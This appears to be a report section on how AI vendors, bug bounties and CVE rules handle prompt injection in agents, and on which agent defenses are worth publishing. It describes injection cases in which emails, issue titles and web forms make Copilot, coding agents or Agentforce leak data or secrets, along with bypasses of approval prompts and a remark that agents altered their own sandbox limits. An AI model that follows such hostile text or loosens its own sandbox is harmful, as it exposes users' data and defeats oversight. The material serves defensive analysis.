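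Only OpenAI sets a numerical threshold for how reliably an attack must work, at 50%. This spares triage staff the hundreds of attempts they might need to reproduce a rare success, but it is a poor measure of the risk to users. An email that works 5% of the time falls far short of the threshold, yet an attacker who keeps sending it may well succeed. The threshold applies to each attack separately, so a report about a model that resists 98% of test attacks could still be valid if one of the remaining attacks worked most of the time.

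Programs favor findings that give engineers something specific to fix. For flaws outside its listed categories, OpenAI may pay if the researcher identifies "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Microsoft may decline to pay for a pattern it is already working to mitigate broadly. Anthropic pays once for several flaws with a single cause. It also warns that it will probably close many reports about bypassing Claude Code's command approvals as duplicates, because it is already working on a wider fix. Brown and Jaycox give a related reason for excluding jailbreaks: a model may have infinitely many, and it is hard to decide when two are the same.

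The CVE rules make a similar distinction among safeguards. Getting past an "inherently imperfect" detector normally isn't a vulnerability unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. Rewording an email until a classifier passes it is therefore weak grounds for a CVE on its own, while getting a command to write outside its sandbox is much stronger grounds, because the sandbox is supposed to block such writes every time. It is also harder to argue that a bypass violates a security policy when the vendor describes the automated reviewer as a best-effort feature, as Anthropic reportedly did with auto mode.

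### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft treated one injection finding almost exactly like a conventional vulnerability. Aim Security, an AI security company, found that an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send private company data to an attacker without the user clicking anything. It named the attack EchoLeak.

Microsoft reserved the identifier CVE-2025-32711 for a Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw on April 9, 2025, according to the CVE record, GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025). TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first “zero-click” attack on an AI agent* reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May. Customers had nothing to install. Microsoft published the record and an advisory on June 11. The advisory called the flaw "AI command injection" and rated it critical, according to SecurityWeek. heise online's *Critical vulnerability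 in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents* reports that Microsoft knew of no exploitation and published only for transparency.

Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 on the usual scale from 0 to 10, while analysts at the US government's National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Both considered the attack easy and the potential loss of confidential data high. Unlike the database's analysts, Microsoft also judged that the damage could spread beyond the vulnerable component and that an attacker might alter some data.

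The record gives no version number because Microsoft runs the service for everyone, so customers can't use the record to find a vulnerable installation. They can still learn from it that company data was exposed for a time, and check their own logs.

### Cursor's one-time approval

CVE-2025-54136 concerns Cursor, the coding agent that Invariant Labs had used to demonstrate tool poisoning. Cursor asked users to approve each MCP server's configuration, including the command that started the server. If someone later changed the command, Cursor ran the new one without asking again. To exploit this, an attacker needed write access to a code project shared with the victim, or to files on the victim's machine.

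This attack works without misleading a model, so it isn't strictly prompt injection. It resembles the "rug pull" described earlier, except that the startup command changes instead of a tool's description.

Check Point Research reported the flaw on July 16, 2025, and GitHub reserved a CVE identifier for it the same day. On July 29, Cursor released a fixed version that asks for approval again after any change, even an added space. The CVE Program published its record, *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), on August 1. The record gives the flaw a severity score of 7.2 (high) and lists version 1.3 as the fix. Cursor also published an advisory, which The Hacker News quotes in *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025).

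The Cursor case became public 16 days after it was reported, probably because there was little to dispute. Cursor already had an approval step, so running an unapproved command violated its own policy, and the fix was obvious. The maintainers of MCP's software kit had never promised such a check, which made it easier for them to leave the handling of rug pulls to the host application.

The CVE record also made the security fix easier to notice. Cursor's release notes didn't explicitly mention it, according to Cyber Security News, so someone who read only the notes would have had no reason to update quickly.

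### Three coding agents in April 2026

Security engineer Aonan Guan and two researchers from Johns Hopkins University found the same weakness in coding agents from three vendors. The agents run inside GitHub Actions, which runs automated jobs on a code project. They read titles and comments that outsiders can write, and they have access to powerful tools and the project's secret keys. Hostile text could make each agent reveal keys. Two of the agents started work automatically, while GitHub's Copilot Agent started only after someone assigned it the hostile issue.

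All three vendors confirmed the finding, but their responses otherwise had little in common, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* and The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*.

| Agent | Vendor's classification | Change | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review (Anthropic) | Critical | Blocked one tool and revised the documentation's security advice | $100 |
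| Gemini CLI Action (Google) | No rating announced | Added protective instructions to the system prompt | $1,337 |
| Copilot Agent (GitHub) | Known architectural limitation | None announced | $500 |

None of the vendors assigned a CVE or published an advisory. Anthropic received its report in October 2025, confirmed that the attack could also steal GitHub tokens, raised the report's severity score from 9.3 to 9.4, and paid $100 in November. Its May 2026 rules offer the same amount for a report that leads to a documentation change, though the rules may have been different in 2025. GitHub first called the finding reported to it a known issue that it couldn't reproduce, then paid for it in March.

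Anthropic first scored the April case 9.3, the same score Microsoft had given EchoLeak, so severity alone doesn't explain why only EchoLeak got a CVE. Customers' need for information doesn't explain it either, because that need was greater in the April case. Microsoft had already repaired Copilot for everyone when it announced EchoLeak, but a company that uses a GitHub integration can pin its setup to one version and keep running that version for months. Guan told Lyons (2026), in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*, that "some of the users are pinned to a vulnerable version".

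### How CVE records describe injection

Other vendors have issued CVEs for injection. In February 2025, GitLab, a code management platform, published one for a flaw that let an attacker use prompt injection to read a private issue. The GCVE record lists the vulnerable versions and the releases that fixed them, as it would for any other bug.

Amazon published a CVE record on November 25, 2026, for Kiro Web, a coding agent that it hosts. Crafted content could cause commands to run in a customer's development environment, but only with certain models, such as GLM-5 and DeepSeek v3.2. Amazon had already fixed the problem and told customers they didn't need to do anything. The record shows that a CVE can cover a flaw that depends on how a particular model behaves, and that a vendor can publish one for a service it hosts.

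These records are hard to count. The Common Weakness Enumeration, the standard list of software weaknesses, has a class for prompt injection called *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, which had 32 CVE records in early December 2026. EchoLeak isn't among them because Microsoft used a broader class that covers any kind of injection. At least one of the 32 seems to be a mistake, since it describes a flaw in how IBM's operating system loads code and doesn't mention a language model. According to the class's own guidance, indirect injection may belong elsewhere if the underlying error was trusting a third-party source. The class therefore fits direct injection better, although bounties pay mainly for indirect injection.

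CVEs and bounties also have different requirements. In November 2026, a security company assigned a medium-severity CVE to a flaw in a monitoring product whose chat assistant could reveal its system prompt. Microsoft's Copilot program lists attempts to leak the system prompt among the findings that typically earn no bounty.

The CVE Board's minutes for October 1, 2025 describe a draft playbook on when flaws in AI products, including prompt injection, should get a CVE identifier. The working group that wrote it emphasized that most problems arise in the applications built around models, not in the models themselves.

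### The dispute over "working as designed"

Vendors reasonably object to treating every successful injection as a vulnerability. If the cause is that language models don't reliably separate instructions from data, no single patch removes it. An advisory would have to list every version as vulnerable and none as fixed, and a security team could never close the ticket. Researchers could also reword attacks indefinitely, and each rewording might look like a new finding.

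Vendors also argue that users accept some risks. Anthropic's bounty rules give the example of a mode that lets Claude Code edit files in the working folder without asking. Other software may then run those files, and Anthropic holds the user who turned on the mode responsible. Many MCP clients similarly treat installing a server as a sign that the user trusts it. According to ThreatCluster's *AI Vendors Downplay Security Flaws in Popular Tools*, a summary of reporting by The Register, Anthropic declined to change an MCP design and called its behavior expected, though researchers said the design put up to 200,000 servers at risk.

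Guan agrees with the vendors about the cause. He told SecurityWeek that prompt injection here "is not a bug" but part of the context that the agent is designed to process. He disagrees with them about disclosure, because a company that uses one of these agents can't see the design discussion between researcher and vendor. Without a CVE, the company's scanners can't flag the problem, and without an advisory, its security team has no reason to check which version it runs. If the vendor only adds a note to the documentation, users won't see it unless they happen to reread that documentation.

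The CVE rules of August 2026 favor disclosure on several of these points:

- A vulnerability should get an identifier whether or not a fix is available.
- The fact that a product uses AI can't be the only reason to refuse one.
- The vendor should publish if other parties need to act or assess their risk.
- If it is still unclear after a good-faith effort whether to assign an identifier, the organization responsible should assign one.

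These rules took effect after the April disclosure, so the disclosure isn't evidence that the three vendors broke them. The rules also address the worry about endless attack wordings, because they assign CVE identifiers to flaws that engineers can fix independently, not to individual attack texts. For example, a hundred emails that exploit the same excessive permission need only one CVE.

The rules give vendors more support on accepted risk. An authorized user's change to the settings normally isn't a vulnerability if its effects are well documented, and even a risky default may not count if it is widely known and consistently documented. This fits Anthropic's position on automatic edits. It also gives vendors a reason to respond to a finding by improving the documentation, since a clearly explained risk is easier to defend as a user's choice.

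The same argument is much weaker for the April findings, because an approval covers a risk only if the person giving it could have known what the risk was. People who installed Anthropic's review agent chose to trust Anthropic, not every stranger who might write a title for the agent to read. Cursor's users had approved one command and got a different one.

Whether there is something specific to fix also depends on whether the product is the model or the whole agent. Nobody can patch a model so that it never follows hostile text, but Anthropic could have given its review agent only the tools that a code review needs. Guan complained that Anthropic blocked a single tool instead. Google added instructions, which also left its agent's tools unchanged. Excessive permissions are an ordinary design flaw that a vendor can fix by removing them, and an advisory could list the affected versions.

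This question is harder for MCP, because a weakness in a shared protocol can appear in hundreds of products. Under the CVE rules, if the specification can be used securely, each product that fails to do so needs its own identifier. Otherwise, the specification gets a single identifier. Clients can detect changed tool definitions by comparing hashes, so on this reading each client described as requiring approval is responsible for unnoticed changes if it skips that check. So even if a protocol's maintainers call its behavior expected, the products built on it may still be vulnerable.

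Vendors don't completely control which findings are published. Threat researchers at Microsoft, a competitor of Anthropic, published a finding that Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action could expose a project's secrets when it processed untrusted content, and customers learned of the risk that way.

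## Why some defenses are treated as routine and others are published

Bounty programs have rules for which attacks researchers should report, but people who build defenses have no such rules for deciding what to publish. Nobody would expect an employer to publish a paper on limiting its office assistant to four tools, yet Google DeepMind published one on CaMeL. Part of the difference comes from security guidance, which lists the controls that every team should already have.

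### The shared baseline

Five sets of guidance on agents or MCP appeared between November 2025 and June 2026. Besides the Frontier Model Forum's brief, they are:

- Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), from an industry group whose contributors include staff of Anthropic, Google and IBM.
- OWASP's *A Practical Guide for Securely Using Third-Party MCP Servers 1.0* (2025), from an open community that has published web security advice for over twenty years.
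- *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies, announced it on May 1.
- NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), from the US National Security Agency.

The OWASP column below follows OWASP's own summary of its guide.

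| Control | Frontier Model Forum | Coalition for Secure AI | OWASP | Six cyber agencies | NSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Allowlists | Directories of vetted tools | Approved servers | Secure server discovery | Approved tools and versions | Internal registry of servers; approved outside addresses |
| Sandboxing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Logging | Yes | Yes, in host, client and server | Not in the summary | Yes | Yes, with exact parameters |
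| Description review | Only as part of vetting a tool | Screen definitions like any untrusted input | Names tool poisoning as a risk | Standard format without persuasive language | Origin checks on newly discovered tools |
| Newer methods | CaMeL, link checks | Hardware that proves which code a server runs | None in the summary | A second agent that checks tasks | Signed messages that expire |

Least privilege and sandboxing appear in all five columns. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the organizations draw on one another's work. The NSA helped write the six agencies' guidance, and the Frontier Model Forum cites OWASP, the Coalition for Secure AI and the NSA.

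The advice on tool descriptions varies most. A company can require plain, standard descriptions for its own tools, as the agencies recommend, but the operator of a hostile server won't comply. A later OWASP guide for people who build servers calls for cryptographic signatures to protect tool definitions, according to Cyber Compliance Watch. As with the signatures discussed earlier, a dishonest publisher can still sign a malicious definition.

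The Frontier Model Forum considers older frameworks from NIST, the US standards institute, still relevant to the infrastructure around an agent. But it notes that the best known, the Cybersecurity Framework, dates from 2014 and wasn't designed for today's agents. NIST has also asked companies for information on securing agents, and Anthropic replied in March 2026.

The six agencies also say organizations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. That advice rules out the high-risk office assistant with access to payroll, no matter how many controls it has.

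Many of the baseline defenses are familiar because many of the threats are too. Of the 34 threats to MCP systems that the Coalition for Secure AI lists, 19 are conventional, such as stolen credentials. Another eight are known threats that take a different form in MCP, including prompt injection and approval fatigue, and seven are specific to MCP, such as tool poisoning. The web developer akulakov makes a similar point in the blog post *OWASP just published an AI agent security cheat sheet. Good*, saying that OWASP had found nothing new but had given the industry a shared baseline. The post names two exceptions, hostile text that persists in an agent's memory and agents that can't verify one another's intentions.

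### Four criteria for reporting a defense

The guidance doesn't explain when a defense is worth publishing. The practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed and surveyed described how they use permission prompts, not how they would make that judgment. The following criteria are therefore inferred from what the guidance treats as routine and what researchers publish, and practitioners might choose others.

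- The mechanism doesn't come straight from ordinary security. The Frontier Model Forum introduces CaMeL as a novel design pattern, but presents sandboxing as established practice.
- The defense offers a guarantee, or someone has tested it against an attacker who knew how it worked.
- Someone has measured its cost in failed tasks, delay or interruptions.
- The result gives other teams a reason to build something differently.

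A defense's mechanism can be only partly new. CaMeL applied data-tracking labels to a plan that a language model writes, but programmers have used such labels in software for decades. Many published defenses also miss at least one criterion. Yu and colleagues measured the cost of parsing tool results but tested the method against only three old attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* proposed no defense, but it gave every team a reason to distrust results from fixed attacks.

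A control can also become routine within months. OpenAI described its check on links in January 2026, and by June the Frontier Model Forum had listed such checks among the controls developers had already built. Policies on tool calls may also become routine. In September, OWASP (2026) announced that it had received the Agent Control Standard, a donated specification for enforcing rules while an agent runs.

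### A tool allowlist and argument-level authorization

A list of permitted tools meets none of the four criteria on its own. Other teams would learn nothing from knowing that the office assistant has four tools, unless the company using it also reported how many tasks failed because they needed a tool it didn't have.

The simplest form of argument-level authorization is also routine, though the approach seems newer. The NSA advises checking every call's inputs against expected ranges and the context in which the tool will use them. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends limiting permissions to specific resources or tool parameters with an existing extension to OAuth, a common standard for delegating access.

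An O'Reilly article gives the example of an agent that approves invoices. Ordinary code rejects any invoice above $50,000 and requires a person's approval above $10,000. If hostile text causes the agent to approve $1.2 million, the code discards the call and notifies someone. The article praises such a layer as "boring, auditable conventional software", a description that also fits the send-mail policy described earlier.

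ToolFence is more than a routine check because it derives its rules from each request, and its developers measured its overhead. But they didn't test it against an adaptive attacker, so it falls short on the second criterion. Mellafe Zuvic's ScopeGate uses fairly ordinary checks, but the ScopeGate paper also found that three popular toolkits don't authorize argument values by default. That finding matters to everyone who builds on those toolkits, with or without ScopeGate. Some argument-level authorization is as routine as an allowlist, so the newsworthy finding may be that people have left it out.

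### A definition hash and a protocol-wide trust label

Software distributors have long used hashes to detect altered files, and the Coalition for Secure AI asks for hash checks on the packages that contain MCP servers. Hashing a tool's definition is a small extension that one client can adopt alone. Shaikh and Montaruli's publishable finding was that none of the frameworks they examined compared definitions over time. A count of how often legitimate servers trigger a new approval would also be worth publishing.

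GitHub and OpenAI have drafted trust labels for MCP that offer no guarantee against a dishonest server. The labels work only if servers supply them and clients interpret them the same way, so their design affects nearly everyone who uses the protocol. Developers therefore have good reason to debate the design in public before anyone measures its effect on attacks.

AttestMCP, a protocol extension from a 2026 paper by Maloyan and Namiot, requires servers to prove what they are entitled to do and each message to carry evidence of its origin. The course notes *Securing MCP & External Integrations* report that it reduced attack success from 52.8% to 12.4%. A message can still be unsafe even when its origin is proven. A client can start comparing hashes today, but AttestMCP gives full protection only when servers adopt it too.

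By these criteria, the hash is routine and the protocol changes are worth publishing. These criteria don't determine which an employer should adopt first. That should be the hash, because it is available now and would catch the rug pull that Invariant Labs described.

### An approval prompt and a measured automated reviewer

Guidance on agents routinely recommends human approval, often with a warning that people may approve actions without checking them. The Frontier Model Forum worries that approval prompts people click through create "the illusion of oversight", and the Coalition for Secure AI lists approval fatigue as a threat. For organizations that can't accept the risk of a dangerous tool call, the Coalition also suggests locking the client's settings so that ordinary users can't turn approval prompts off. Users can still approve these prompts without reading them, and most testers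 in Anthropic's study approved the dangerous command they were shown.

The six agencies already recommend an automated reviewer, although it sounds like the newer idea. In one line of their guidance, they advise organizations to have a second agent check new tasks against policy before execution. They give no error rate and do not say what the second agent should read.

O'Reilly's article rejects this approach, arguing that a second language model brings back the original weakness, so the check must be fixed code. It makes an exception for judgments that no rule can express, such as whether an email is phishing. For these, it recommends letting a model decide and limiting the damage from mistakes by keeping actions reversible and asking a person about the most serious ones.

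The objection is sound, but it doesn't establish how often reviewers fail or whether they do better than the tired people they replace. Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on both kinds of error, and outside researchers then found much higher miss rates on ambiguous requests. Unlike the agencies' one-line recommendation, these results can help other teams decide what a reviewer should read and which actions it should never approve.

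The tester study also produced a finding worth publishing about the most routine control. In both cases, the finding was worth publishing because it came from measurement. A defense's age doesn't reliably predict whether there is something to report about it.

### What goes unreported

Treating some defenses as routine and others as worth publishing can mislead people about which matter most. OWASP compared its experts' 2026 ranking of risks with thousands of real incidents. Excessive agency, which means giving an agent more tools, permissions or freedom than it needs, came third. Michael Bargury of Zenity, a company that supports the project, said it was the risk for which the experts' ranking most clearly matched the incident record. The remedy is mostly least privilege, which is the least novel control in the table.

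An incident count shows that missing permission limits contribute to real damage, and Anthropic's internal exercise with stolen credentials suggests the same. The count can't measure how much harm least privilege has prevented, because an attack that fails for lack of permission may never be recorded as an incident.

When a routine control fails, the public usually hears about an attack on a product. In September 2025, researchers at the security company Noma disclosed ForcedLeak, a flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce. According to O'Reilly's article, an attacker could put hostile text in a web form for sales inquiries. When an employee later asked the agent to process the inquiry, the agent would send customer data to an outside server. The server's domain was on Salesforce's allowlist but had expired, and the researchers bought it for about five dollars.

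The case shows why any company with an allowlist should check who owns the domains on it. It doesn't show how many entries go out of date in a typical list, or how much work it takes to keep one current. Poireault reported a talk in which Ariel Fogel said that allowlists had made some attacks easier, because the commands the attacker needed were already approved, and that some agents' output had changed the limits of their own sandboxes. Both warnings are useful, but Fogel didn't say how often either problem occurs.

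Often nobody has data on how well a defense works. The NSA reports that many MCP implementations log little or nothing, and that many have no authentication. A team without logs can't count the attacks its sandbox stopped or the legitimate calls it broke. It may also mistake a lack of known incidents for safety. O'Reilly's article calls this the normalization of deviance, in which each uneventful day makes the next risky connection feel safer.

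Publication can distort the record of new defenses too. Suppose twenty teams each test a filter that does nothing, and each test has a 5% chance of showing a benefit by luck. The chance that at least one filter appears to work is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

if the tests are independent. If only the teams with good results publish, readers see a promising filter and none of the failures. This example shows how the bias arises, not how large it is for agent defenses. The twelve defenses in *The Attacker Moves Second* had a different problem, since most of their original results were accurate for attacks that made no attempt to adapt. Both problems make published defenses look better than they are, and independent retesting is the best remedy for both.

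### Deployment before papers

The usual reply is that familiar controls need to be installed more than they need to be studied. The NSA's account of a flaw in MCP Inspector, a program for testing servers, supports this. The program accepted unverified input, which let an attacker run code on the developer's machine. Developers had known about that kind of mistake long before MCP existed. Checking the input would have prevented the flaw, and another paper on the technique probably would not have helped.

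Guidance is more useful than research to a security team that has to argue for a budget or question a vendor. A checklist works for this even if its items aren't original. A blog post on OWASP's cheat sheet compares the sheet to OWASP's early lists of web risks, which gave developers a common minimum standard.

The Frontier Model Forum, the NSA and the six agencies recommend controls without giving an attack success rate or a false positive rate for any of them. An employer deciding whether to restrict the office assistant's network access needs to know how many ordinary tasks will fail and how often someone must update the access list. Companies that already run such controls could report in a page how many calls the controls blocked, what share of those were legitimate, and how many hours upkeep took. Such a report wouldn't qualify as a new mechanism, but it could help more employers than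 another filter would.

### Keeping a filter's details secret

Some defenders have good reasons not to publish everything. An attacker who has a copy of a filter can test variations of an email in private and send only the one that gets through. Without a copy, they have to send the failures too, which may get them noticed and blocked.

This justifies withholding a filter's patterns, its detection threshold and a trained classifier's parameters, but not the filter's error rates. Outsiders can't distinguish a company that is hiding a poor result from one that is protecting a good filter, so customers have reason to doubt a claim that nobody outside the company can test.

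The benefit of secrecy also depends on the kind of control. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns everything about it except the key. A rule that the office assistant may write only to addresses on a client's record comes close to this standard, because an attacker who reads the rule still can't add an address to the record. A list of suspicious phrases falls far short, because anyone who reads it knows which phrases to avoid. Attackers can also learn much of a secret filter's behavior by sending it messages, so secrecy only slows them down.

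A company can publish the filter's design, the test method and both error rates, and give the working details only to outside testers who agree to keep them private. The six agencies likewise recommend sharing evaluation findings across the field and actionable intelligence with trusted partners. Testers can also keep details private, as Trajectory Labs did with its attack scenarios, so that a company can't tune its products to them.
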